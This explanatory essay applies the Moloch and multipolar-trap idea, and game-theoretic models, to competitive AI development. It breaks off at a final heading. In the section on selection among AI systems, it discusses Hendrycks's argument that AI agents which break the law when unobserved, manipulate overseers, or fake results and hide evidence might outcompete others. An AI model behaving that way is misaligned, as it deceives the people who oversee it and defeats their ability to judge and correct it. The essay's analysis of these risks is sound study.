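# Multipolar traps and the Moloch metaphor in competitive AI development

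## What is a multipolar trap, and why do people call it Moloch?

In a multipolar trap, several competitors each gain by sacrificing a value they share, so all of them end up worse off and none can stop alone. "Multipolar" means that several parties make the decisions, with no single one in charge. *Moloch*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, gives the example of scientists competing for research grants. A scientist who spends more time on applications does better than colleagues who spend less, so the colleagues spend more time too. The total grant money stays the same, and everyone loses hours of research. Anyone who refused to join in would soon lose their place to someone who did. If they all promised to cap their hours, each would have a reason to cheat.

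"Moloch" is a nickname for whatever keeps such traps going when nobody wants them. The name comes from the Hebrew Bible, by way of a 1950s poem and then a 2014 essay by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Since 2023, people have applied it to the race between companies, and between states, to build increasingly capable AI. People who use the name this way claim that many of those in the race would rather go slower but cannot.

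### Equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the definition more exact. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be good, as when everybody drives on the right and nobody would gain by switching to the left. A multipolar trap is a bad equilibrium, in which every party would prefer a different set of choices but none can get there by acting alone.

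The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Police hold two suspects in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one betrays the other, the betrayer goes free and the silent one serves three years. If both betray, each serves two. Consider either prisoner's choice. If the partner stays silent, betraying means going free instead of serving one year. If the partner betrays, betraying means serving two years instead of three. Each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does, so both serve two years when they could have served one. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and betrayal "defecting". Neither prisoner has made a mistake, and warning them about the bad result would change nothing, because both can already foresee it.

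### From Leviticus to "Howl"

The word Moloch appears eight times in the standard Hebrew text of the Bible, including five times in Leviticus, which forbids the Israelites to give their children to Moloch. Readers long took Moloch to be the name of a Canaanite god. In 1935 Otto Eissfeldt argued from inscriptions in the language of Carthage that the word meant a kind of sacrifice and that no such god had existed. A growing number of scholars agree, though the question is still open. The image of Moloch as a bull-headed idol with its arms stretched over a fire came later and has been common since the Middle Ages. By the nineteenth century, writers were using the name for any cause that demanded terrible sacrifices.

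Allen Ginsberg used it that way in "Howl", which he wrote in 1954 and 1955 and published in 1956. The first part of the poem describes friends who broke down or were ruined. The second part blames Moloch, naming it 39 times by the count in the Language Log post *"Moloch's bargain"?*, and depicts it as a body made of armies, banks, factories and skyscrapers. Ginsberg told a class in 1995 that the second part is about what had caused so much alienation and crack-up in America (Allen Ginsberg Project, *Georgian Court Q & A*, 2024). He said Moloch starts out there as an external god, which he identified with "hyper-technology" and "hyper-industrialization", and ends up as "Moloch within the mind". He considered this last phrase the climax of the poem, and told the students not to believe anyone who located the trouble outside the mind.

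### Alexander's question

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, again located the problem outside the individual. The essay, published on his blog Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014, reads Ginsberg's lines as an answer to the question of what causes prisons, smokestacks and asylums when the earth could be fair and people happy. Alexander credited the question to a work by C. S. Lewis called "Hierarchy of Philosophers", but Mark Liberman of Language Log could not find the work and decided that the reference was a joke. Alexander then sharpened the question with a scene from the *Principia Discordia*, a mock scripture, in which a man complains to a goddess that people everywhere are hurting each other. She asks what is wrong with that, if it is what they want. He replies that nobody wants it and everybody hates it, and she says that in that case they should stop.

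Many commentators on "Howl" say capitalism keeps the system going even though everyone hates it. Alexander accepted that as a large part of the answer, but his own answer comes close to "nobody". Each person responds sensibly to incentives that everyone else's behaviour creates, and together those responses produce a system that none of them would have chosen. He kept the demon's name because he thought picturing the system as an agent shows how little it resembles one. His view departs from Ginsberg's, in which Moloch is in the mind and a person can hope to throw it out, because one person's change of heart does very little to change the incentives between people.

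Alexander's first illustration is deliberately absurd. It builds on a possibility mentioned in passing by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the long-term risks of technology. Bostrom had suggested that a dystopia could last without a dictator even if every citizen, including the leaders, hated it. In Alexander's example, a country has two rules. The first is that everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks. The second is that if anyone breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it, everyone else must unite to kill that person. The second rule also applies to itself, so anyone who refuses to help kill a rule-breaker would be the next to die. A citizen who wants to stop the shocks therefore expects the neighbours to attack, even though they hate the shocks too. The rules can last without anyone believing in them, as long as each citizen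 expects the others to follow them.

The citizens of this imaginary country could escape if they all stopped on the same morning and each trusted the rest to have stopped, because nobody would then have any reason to start again. The two prisoners cannot escape this way, because each still does better by betraying the other even after they have promised to stay silent. Alexander counts both cases as traps of the same kind, but the citizens need a signal they can all believe, while the prisoners need someone to punish whoever talks.

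### Fourteen traps and one principle

Alexander then listed fourteen cases from ordinary life, theory and biology. In the first ten, competition is intense, and those who refuse to sacrifice the value at stake are outcompeted.

Alexander's list of examples begins with the prisoner's dilemma and the dollar auction, in which people bid for a one-dollar bill and the runner-up must also pay. Someone who has bid 95 cents against a rival's dollar loses 95 cents by stopping, but only five cents by bidding $1.05 and winning. The bidding therefore climbs, and Alexander says it can reach ten dollars. The list also includes fish farmers who pollute a lake they all depend on, and rats that multiply on an island until food runs short. The rats that give up art to forage outbreed the rest, and after some generations no rat makes art. In the cancer example, cells that copy themselves outgrow the cells that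 cooperate, eventually killing the body and themselves.

The other five are about people making a living or governing. A clothing manufacturer would like to pay its workers more, but would lose customers to cheaper rivals. Parents take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools, and end up with the same houses they would have got on one income. Farming peoples displaced hunter-gatherers, even if hunting and gathering was the more enjoyable life. Large countries spend between 5 and 30 percent of their budgets on defence, because a country that spent too little would risk invasion. Governments cut taxes and regulations to attract business from each other. This is the original "race to the bottom," in which each party lowers a standard because its rivals have done so or may do so.

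In the last four cases, something outside the competition, usually social stigma, keeps it in check. The competition ruins nobody, but it prevents an improvement that nearly everyone would welcome. Employers judge applicants by the college they attended, so students pay for college whether or not they learn anything there. Scientists know of better statistical methods, but the first to adopt them would publish duller results than their colleagues, and the first journal to print negative findings would seem duller than its competitors. Officials maintain corporate subsidies, which Alexander put at around $100 billion a year in the United States, because those who oppose them may lose corporate support to rivals who don't. Members of Congress serve their home districts at the expense of the country, and voters reward them for it. Only 9 percent of Americans approved of Congress, while 62 percent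 of those who could name their own representative approved of that representative.

The second group looks easier to escape than Alexander suggested. A scientist can praise colleagues who are slightly stricter than average and criticise those who are slightly laxer. This requires little sacrifice and no agreement, and it could raise the standard of a whole field over time. The sweatshop owner can't make a similarly small change if even a slight rise in wages would put them out of business.

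Alexander drew one principle from all fourteen examples. Competitors who all want more of something, X, get a chance to gain it by giving up some other value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest die out. Once every survivor has taken it, their relative positions are the same as before, but all are worse off in absolute terms. This repeats with each new opportunity until they have nothing left to trade away.

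This is too strong as a description of the whole list. Journals that print negative findings lose some prestige, but they don't die out. Cancer cells do die out or spread, but they want nothing, so the competition frustrates no shared wish. Alexander also granted that the world is much less grim than the principle implies, and he named four things that hold the process back, including spare resources and coordination. For a permanent escape, he hoped for a "gardener", a single power strong enough to end the competition. Putting a real competition on the list therefore requires evidence that the competitors value what they are giving up, that giving it up helps them win, and that one who stopped would lose out without changing what the others do.

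### How the name reached AI

A frontier AI company is one that builds the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, lead the field in late 2026. The current rush began when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022 and it was immediately popular. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) describes how the larger companies responded. Microsoft built the technology into its search engine, Bing, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". At Google, a manager declared a "Code Red", and the company turned its attention to AI projects and set up a fast-track review to release them sooner.

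Haste worries people because engineers train a model on large amounts of data instead of writing out its behaviour, and they cannot fully explain why it does what it does. The model may also pursue something other than what they meant. For example, a program told to get the highest score in a racing game may drive in circles collecting coins and never finish the course. Finding such faults takes time, which a company in a hurry does not have. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asks about harms ranging from floods of propaganda to the automation of all jobs and nonhuman minds that might "outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist who signed it, told Struckman and Kupiec that software developers normally release a product, see what goes wrong and revise it. He feared that with AI there may be a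 case where "you only have one shot at getting something right".

The institute, a nonprofit under the physicist Max Tegmark, published the letter on 22 March 2023. The idea of Moloch was already circulating there, as six days earlier it had released a podcast episode titled *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023). The letter does not mention Moloch, but its reasoning is close to Alexander's. The signatories described AI companies as "locked in an out-of-control race" and asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. Those conditions make sense if any company that paused alone would fall behind its rivals. About a month later,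 Tegmark told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Moloch was responsible for the state of AI development.

The companies did not pause. A year on, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, was still writing for the institute about an "out-of-control and unregulated race", and in September 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. That statement has 134,015 signatures on the institute's count, against 31,810 for the 2023 letter. (Struckman and Kupiec put the earlier figure above 50,000.)

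Struckman and Kupiec, two students at MIT, wanted to know why experts had signed the letter. They emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. The signatories agreed that development was going too fast, but almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

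Several signatories blamed competition. Phillip Isola of MIT, who had once spent a year at OpenAI, said that "this is all happening because of competition", for power as well as money. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan said that the companies feared a winner-takes-all contest. He thought they had no wish to destroy the world, but that a pause was unlikely, partly because none of them trusted the others to keep to it. This closely resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia hoped that the letter would give cautious companies some cover. That May, Yoshua Bengio, another signatory and a co-winner of the Turing Award, called the race "a vicious circle" and the companies' competitive strategy "unhealthy", Fortune (2023) reported.

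Other signatories gave different explanations. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, pointed to the "once-in-a-lifetime chance" to be the person who delivers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, and doubted that anyone with that chance would let ethicists stand in the way. The roboticist Alan Winfield blamed profit and a habit of "bad engineering". People moved by ambition or bad habits are not trapped, since they are doing what they want or what they have always done.

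The study is weak evidence for either account. It was a course paper, about a quarter of the people approached contributed, the students deliberately over-represented MIT, and everyone in the sample had already signed a letter about an AI race. The Moloch framing is also largely the students' own. They open with Ginsberg's verses and refer to "Moloch-driven" forces throughout, but they report that Tegmark was the only signatory who used the name.

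Boeree, a former professional poker player, did more than most to popularize the metaphor. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, she described people who sacrificed their children to Moloch in order to win wars. The verses in Leviticus contain no such bargain, but it fits the modern meaning well because the worshippers give up what they love most for an advantage over a rival. Later in 2023 she gave a TED talk warning that AI companies might sacrifice safety to get ahead, and called for leaders willing to change the game so that companies would compete on safety instead. When she posted the talk on a forum, a reader who works on AI alignment and game theory approved of nearly all of it except the appeal to leaders. The reader wrote that willingness might not help at all, because a chief executive who tried to stop playing the game might simply get fired. The reader's guess was that it mattered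 more how much freedom leaders have to refuse and what they would lose by refusing.

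## How can competition destroy something that nobody wants to lose?

Even a chief executive who is free to refuse may achieve nothing by refusing. Alexander showed how with a story about fish farms in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he wrote around 2012, quoted in the Moloch essay and reposted in 2017. The FAQ is a critique of the belief that markets always do better than governments.

### The fish farms

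A thousand identical farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Waste from each farm lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month. When all thousand pollute, each loses $1,000 and earns nothing. Then someone invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If every farm uses one, each earns $700.

An owner called Steve gets tired of paying and switches his filter off. His waste costs everyone $1, so he earns $999 and the others earn $699. In general, if *k* farms run without filters, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k* dollars.

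| Farms without a filter | Profit without a filter | Profit with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 999 | $1 | −$299 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

Alexander gives all of these figures except those in the row for 999 farms, which follow from his assumptions. A farm that filters alone starts with $1,000, loses $999 to its neighbours' waste and pays $300 for the filter.

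An owner who switches off a filter saves $300 and loses $1 to dirtier water, a gain of $299 whatever the other owners do. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, or $999 in total. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. The first polluters earn more than before, but once more than 300 farms have switched off their filters, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they started with. A polluter who switched the filter back on alone would still lose another $299.

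In the story, Steve notices this and persuades everyone except Mike to sign a pact. Mike then earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and the pact falls apart. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't filter. He cites the collapse of Canada's northern cod fishery in reply to readers who think the farmers would keep to the pact without a king. Environmentalists warned of the collapse, but no crew wanted to catch less when its competitors would take the fish it left.

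Agreement is more feasible with Alexander's numbers than his story suggests. If 600 farms filter and 400 don't, the 600 earn $300 each, compared with nothing if no farm filters, even though the other 400 benefit from the cleaner water without paying for it. Any group of more than 300 farms can profit by filtering, even if the rest don't. Keeping the group together is difficult because each member could gain $299 by leaving while the others kept filtering. But if the pact ended as soon as anyone left, a member who left would lose $300.

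### Incentives and selection

The owners switch off their filters because they can see the cost of leaving them on. This is an incentive effect, in which a competitor gives up a value because it expects to lose otherwise. Alexander's sweatshop owner likewise keeps wages down for fear of cheaper rivals.

The rats on Alexander's island lose their art in a different way. The artists starve slightly more often than the rats that only look for food, until no artists are left, even though none of them decided to stop. This is a selection effect, in which competitors that keep a value lose and are replaced by others that never held it.

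The incentive effect needs competitors who look ahead and believe that their rivals will undercut them. The belief doesn't have to be true, and nobody has to go bankrupt. A factory owner who wrongly thinks a pay rise would ruin him will still hold wages down. Selection works without foresight but usually takes longer, because competitors must differ and pass on their habits, and some must actually fail and be replaced. In a real market the two effects often occur together, since other owners become afraid when they see a few generous firms fail.

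The two cases call for different remedies. The sweatshop owner might welcome a minimum wage, because it would bind his rivals too. But such a law has willing supporters only while some owners still want to pay more. Once the foragers have filled the island, no rats are left who would agree to bring art back. Someone would have had to protect the artists earlier, or change what it takes to survive.

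Changing what it takes to survive can backfire badly. In *Studies On Slack*, a 2020 essay, Alexander describes an experiment in which scientists divided insects into groups, killed any group that grew too large and gave better conditions to groups that stayed small. They hoped to breed insects that had fewer offspring. Instead, the insects evolved to eat each other's young, which kept the groups small and let the cannibals have as many offspring as before.

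The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a related criticism in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He thinks the Moloch essay doesn't adequately separate losses that every competitor would like to avoid from contests that good values lose. Two countries in an arms race would both rather spend less, so they have something to negotiate about. To illustrate the second, harder problem, Carlsmith imagines a race to settle the galaxies against "locusts", beings that want only to consume resources as fast as possible. If burning a whole galaxy gets them to the next one 1 percent faster, they will burn it. No treaty would tempt them, because they like burning things. Competitors with better values could try to copy the locusts' methods and do something better with what they won, but they would have to burn the galaxies they hoped to use. Similarly, someone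 who refuses to lie can't copy a strategy that depends on lying.

### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, thinks selection could act on AI systems themselves. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions for natural selection that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out. The members of a population must differ from each other (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). These conditions don't require genes, so they can also hold for ideas, companies or software.

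The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, makes the claim exact. If every copy is faithful to its original, the equation reads

Δz̄ = cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄

where *z* is the strength of some trait in a given variant, *w* is the number of copies that variant leaves, and a bar marks an average. The average strength of the trait rises whenever variants with more of it tend to leave more copies.

Small advantages compound quickly. Suppose half of all AI agents follow the rule "don't break the law" and the other half follow "don't get caught breaking the law". The rules are Hendrycks's, but the numbers are illustrative. If the less scrupulous agents leave 10 percent more copies than the others in each round, they make up 72 percent of the total after ten rounds and more than 99 percent after fifty.

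Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three conditions. He argues that there will be many different agents because companies, armies and private users want different things. Developers build new systems from older code, data and training methods, and they imitate their rivals' successes. People keep and copy the agents that work best or seem to.

Hendrycks worries about which AI agents will come out ahead. An agent that is willing to break the law when nobody is looking has more options than one that never will. An agent that manipulates its overseers may persuade them to give it more freedom. Companies that check every decision will lose business to companies that trust their AIs and move faster. Hendrycks calls the winning agents "selfish" because of how they behave, whatever they intend, just as a cuckoo that leaves its egg in another bird's nest needn't mean any harm. He adds that AI generations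 could one day last minutes, so changes that take thousands of years in biology might happen very fast. On this view, it isn't enough for some developers to build AIs that care about people, because others will build less caring ones that outcompete them.

AI development already meets the conditions of variation and retention, and some models clearly spread faster than others. It is less clear that selfish models will spread faster. One of Hendrycks's own examples, the history of web browsers, suggests otherwise, because users did the selecting and on the whole selected for what they wanted. Browsers differed, built on earlier versions and competed for users. Internet Explorer got a reputation for being slow and insecure, people stopped using it, and Microsoft retired it in 2022.

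The argument therefore depends on there being a reason why people would choose AI agents badly, and there are at least two. They may be unable to tell a good agent from a deceptive one, since an agent that fakes its results and hides the evidence looks just like one that did the work. Or they may not mind the deception, because the agent deceives someone else on their behalf. Both are plausible, but how much they matter depends on how well people can inspect these systems and who bears the damage.

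Beren Millidge raises a broader objection in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), arguing that human values evolved through the same harsh competition that produced all the complexity of life, and so are not arbitrary. If so, competition made the things Alexander fears it will destroy. But it may not make them again. Hendrycks notes that even selfish people depend heavily on others to get what they want, whereas AIs may eventually not depend on anyone.

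### What holds competition back

Alexander gave four reasons why there is still plenty of art and leisure, even though competition can wear away whatever doesn't help someone win.

The first is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat, until their offspring and other arrivals use it up. Alexander thinks people today are living through such a windfall. The economist Robin Hanson explains modern morals similarly in *The past and future of good and evil*, suggesting that selection between cultures has been weak for the last few centuries and that wealth, health and peace have left people unusually free to indulge their moral preferences.

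The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of room to spare "slack". A competitor with slack, from savings or a safe lead, can keep a value that puts it at a disadvantage without being displaced. Slack can also make a competitor stronger in the long run. In *Studies On Slack*, Alexander imagines animals that need three separate mutations to get a working eye. Each part requires 1 percent more food and is useless without the others. Under total competition, an animal with only one part always loses to its eyeless neighbours, so the species never evolves eyes, even though a sighted animal would beat them all. If food is plentiful, an animal with one part may survive long enough to have descendants with all three. In Alexander's account, high tariffs similarly protected Toyota while it worked out the production methods it later used to beat American carmakers. An AI company with slack could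 likewise pay for safety research that won't be useful for years.

Physical limits also restrain competition. Slaves who get no food or sleep do very little work, so even an owner who cares only about profit has to feed them and let them rest. A woman can have only about one baby every nine months, which slows any sect that hopes to outbreed its neighbours.

Competitors also have to please customers and workers. Alexander's example is a coffee plantation in Ethiopia. If the coffee gets too bad, Americans won't buy it, and if the pay gets too low, Ethiopians won't work there. This protects only what those people know and care about. If a new pesticide raised the yield but made coffee drinkers ill, and they didn't know why, the plantation would be under pressure to use it. Politicians similarly have to please voters, who can also miss things.

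The last restraint is coordination, which Alexander reduces to agreements and a way to enforce them. Governments enforce agreements with laws and police, and students enforce them by shunning classmates who cheat. Coordination is the only one of the four restraints that he calls a good reason for hope.

Alexander expects technology to weaken all of these restraints. A robot doesn't need food or sleep. Digital minds that could copy themselves would use up any surplus almost as soon as it appeared. When a machine picks coffee more cheaply than a person, the plantation has no reason to keep its pickers happy, and people without wages have little influence as customers. Better propaganda makes it easier to win an election without governing well. The internet helps people organise, but it also allows trade that no government can trace. People could not enforce an agreement on an AI more powerful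 than all of them together.

The point about copying is the most convincing of these. A population falls into a Malthusian trap, growing until everyone is barely surviving, only if it grows whenever it has more resources. In most of the world, people have had fewer children as they became richer, which has kept them out of the trap. But a company has a reason to keep adding copies of an AI agent until the next copy would earn less than its computer costs. That would hold down the earnings of anyone doing the same work. It would not necessarily make people poor, since they might own the computers or tax the companies that do.

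### How common are such traps?

Mowshowitz thinks Alexander described a world much worse than the real one. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, he goes through the fourteen traps and finds that most only partly hold in practice. Coffee doesn't keep getting poisoned. Most communities get most people to pitch in. Scientists have been working together to challenge bad statistics. Even arms races have limits, as the United States has long complained that its allies spend too little on defence.

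Mowshowitz argues in *Perfect Competition* that Alexander's principle holds only in a kind of market that hardly ever exists. Economists call competition perfect when there are many buyers and sellers, they all know everything relevant, the products are identical, and firms can enter and leave freely. Prices then fall to the cost of production, and a seller who spends money on anything else goes out of business. Mowshowitz accepts the mathematics. But if even one of the conditions fails, sellers may have money left over to spend on things they care about. Farmers' markets are a common textbook example of near-perfect competition, and he thinks even they are highly imperfect.

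Mowshowitz adds that people often do the damage by expecting perfect competition when it isn't there. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. Both players know they will betray each other in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A manager who is sure that rivals will eventually become ruthless can reason the same way and become ruthless now, so the forecast alone can create the incentive.

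Mowshowitz also describes a worse kind of market, which he calls "super-perfect" competition. Too many companies invest heavily, each hoping to dominate later. They can't leave without giving up what they have spent, so they keep selling at a loss. His examples include ride-hailing apps and the dollar auction. He also limits his optimism to the present, saying that humanity's good record would not be enough against artificial general intelligence.

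Another blogger, in a point-by-point reply to Alexander's essay, thought it was wrong to treat people as 100 percent selfish and suggested that 95 percent would change the result. That change alone wouldn't be enough on the fish farms. Running a filter costs its owner a net $299 and saves the other owners $999 in total, so an owner would have to value a neighbour's dollar about 30 percent as much as their own before choosing to filter. At 5 percent, the neighbours' savings would count for only about $50.

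A little goodwill achieves more when people use it to make rules. The blogger's answer to the fish-farm problem is a contract that takes effect only if all thousand owners sign, with a court to fine anyone who breaks it. Each owner then chooses between earning $700 and earning nothing, and any fine above $299 leaves a cheater worse off. Alexander had already argued that such arrangements just reinvent government. A more practical problem is that one owner could refuse to sign unless the others pay. Each of them stands to gain $700, so that owner could demand nearly $700,000 in total.

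Goodwill also does little against selection. An owner who is the only one to filter, out of kindness, loses $299 every month and will eventually have to sell the farm, perhaps to someone less willing to filter.

### People who govern a commons

Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, found many communities that had solved problems like the fish farmers'. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for decades or centuries. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best spots. In the 1970s they began to list the spots each September and draw lots for them. Every day each boat moved to the next spot, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The rules were easy to enforce, because the fisher whose turn it was would soon find anyone who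 had taken the spot.

In the arrangements that lasted, people knew who was entitled to use the resource, and the users did the monitoring themselves or hired someone who answered to them. Penalties started small and grew for repeat offenders. Communities without such features often failed. At Bodrum, also in Turkey, trawlers and other newcomers crowded in, and the fishers never agreed on rules that worked.

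Ostrom's evidence gives good reason to think that people can protect a shared lake without a ruler. It doesn't show that they always will, since she included failures and chose her cases carefully. Each case was within a single country, had between 50 and 15,000 users, and involved people who could seriously harm each other but not outsiders.

### Which conditions does AI development meet?

Frontier AI is far from perfect competition. There are only a few leading companies, their models differ, and a newcomer needs an enormous amount of money to join them, so the leaders have some slack. A company that spends a little more on safety is unlikely to go bankrupt, whereas a garment maker that raises wages might. Selection among AI companies is therefore probably weak for now. The incentive effect could still be strong, because it needs only the fear of falling behind. Companies that spend heavily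 in the hope of dominating a future market may also be closer to Mowshowitz's super-perfect competition than to competition that leaves them slack.

How much slack competitors have depends on what they are competing over. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes competition over date, cost and performance. If the first company to build some system gains a decisive advantage, a rival whose system is twice as capable and half the price but arrives 100 days later will lose, so a company could lose the race by spending three extra months on testing. If AI agents instead spread through the economy over several decades, a delay matters much less, but the most successful designs have time to crowd out the others, and Hendrycks's argument is strongest in this case.

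Selection already moves faster among models than among companies, because developers replace their models every few months. But for now, people decide which models to build and use, and they can reject the ones they catch misbehaving. That protection is weakest where the harm is hard to see or falls on someone other than the customer.

With so few companies, agreeing on rules should be easier than it was for a thousand fish farmers. Checking that everyone follows the rules would be harder, because a company can't look into a rival's data centre and see what it is training, whereas a fisher at Alanya could see a boat in the wrong place. The companies could also harm many people outside the agreement, the kind of case Ostrom left out. They might agree on rules that suit them all but still leave everyone else exposed to the risk.

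## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think nobody can stop the AI race usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, whether or not they use the term. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that if the race is close, any arms control for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) looks "extremely unstable", because each side would be tempted to break out of the agreement and would fear that the other was about to. Hunter Ash wrote online in 2026 that the winner would take everything, so "we cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, quotes them both and argues that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model.

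Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or some other game depends on what each competitor expects to get from each outcome. A change in the odds of a disaster alone can turn one game into another.

### Three versions of the same race

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100. Each can race, or it can pace, which means slowing its AI's capability growth, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. If they make the same choice, they split the prize equally. If only one races, it takes the whole prize. A disaster leaves both with 0. If both pace, the chance of disaster is 5 percent, so each expects 95 percent of 50, or 47.5. These numbers are invented, but only the ranking of the payoffs determines which type of game this is.

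In Case A, the chance of disaster is 20 percent if one company races and 40 percent if both do. A lone racer has an expected payoff of 80 (80 percent of 100), while two racers have an expected payoff of 30 each (60 percent of 50).

| Case A: payoff to a company that... | if its rival paces | if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| paces | 47.5 | 0 |
| races | 80 | 30 |

Racing pays more in both columns, so both companies race and get 30 when they could have had 47.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

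Case B has the same prize but a more dangerous technology. The chance of disaster is 60 percent with one racer and 80 percent with two.

| Case B: payoff to a company that... | if its rival paces | if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| paces | 47.5 | 0 |
| races | 40 | 10 |

Now a company does better to pace if its rival paces, and to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either could catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one in which both pace and one in which both race, and both companies prefer the first. (*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the same structure a trust dilemma.)

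In Case C, the chance of disaster is 40 percent with one racer and 80 percent with two, and losing is less bad. A company that paces while its rival races still gets something worth 30 if the rival wins safely, perhaps because it can use the winner's technology. Its expected payoff is therefore 60 percent of 30, or 18.

| Case C: payoff to a company that... | if its rival paces | if its rival races |
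|---|---|---|
| paces | 47.5 | 18 |
| races | 60 | 10 |

This is a game of chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. Similarly, each company would most like to race while the other paces, but would rather be the one that paces than have both race. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one company races and the other paces.

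Two companies that are racing could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because racing is an equilibrium in both. Telling the games apart requires knowing what a company would do if it were certain its rival would slow down.

### What a promise is worth

In Case A, as with the two prisoners, a promise alone does not remove the incentive to cheat. A company gains 32.5 by breaking its promise if its rival keeps theirs, and 30 if the rival cheats too. A guaranteed penalty of 33 for racing would make pacing the better choice whatever the rival did. If inspectors caught only half the cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 65. It would also have to take effect before the cheating company became too powerful to punish.

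In the stag hunt, neither side gains by racing against a rival who is pacing, so an agreement needs no penalty, but each side must be confident that the other will pace. If *q* is the probability that the rival paces, the expected payoff is 47.5*q* for pacing and 40*q* + 10(1 − *q*) for racing, so pacing is better only when *q* is above about 57 percent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* concludes that, in a stag hunt, the hard part of a treaty is verification and assurance.

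Even here, a bare promise provides less assurance than it might seem to. A company that secretly planned to race would make the same promise as an honest one, because persuading its rival to pace would raise its own payoff from 10 to 40. Letting inspectors into its data centres would be more convincing, because a cheat would find that harder to fake.

In chicken, trust can make things worse, because a company that is sure its rival will pace does best to race. Each company therefore has a reason to look committed to racing, for instance by promising investors a release date it can't easily take back. A rival that believes this does better to pace, which yields 18, than to race, which yields 10. In the other two games, a company doesn't gain by pacing when it knows its rival will race. Keeping both companies pacing would still take a penalty, but any penalty above 12.5 would be enough.

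### How dangerous does racing have to be?

In the three tables, pacing is the best reply to pacing only if a lone racer has more than a 52.5 percent chance of causing a disaster. Ash similarly thought that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". But the threshold in the tables is this high because a disaster's payoff is no worse than getting nothing.

The philosophy teacher's model drops that assumption. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. Winning with an AI that does what its makers intend is worth *W*, and losing control of it costs everyone *D*. A side that builds alone gains on average only if the chance of losing control is below

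*q\** = *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The race is a prisoner's dilemma below *q\** and a stag hunt above it. If a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good, *q\** is 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, *q\** is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, *q\** is 1 percent. The formula doesn't include how bad losing the race would be, because that matters only to a side whose rival is building.

It is hard to decide how large *W* is. One reader of the post pointed out that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Such a leader might accept a considerable risk.

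Defeat does matter in a model by three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country hurries, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A careful country facing a hasty one still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

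(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by hurrying while the other is careful. If *A* is 100, *B* is 30 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 21. Once the shared cost exceeds that gain, mutual caution also becomes an equilibrium, as in the stag hunt. Raising *B*, for example by guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits, has the same effect as making the danger more obvious.

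### Grace's argument against racing

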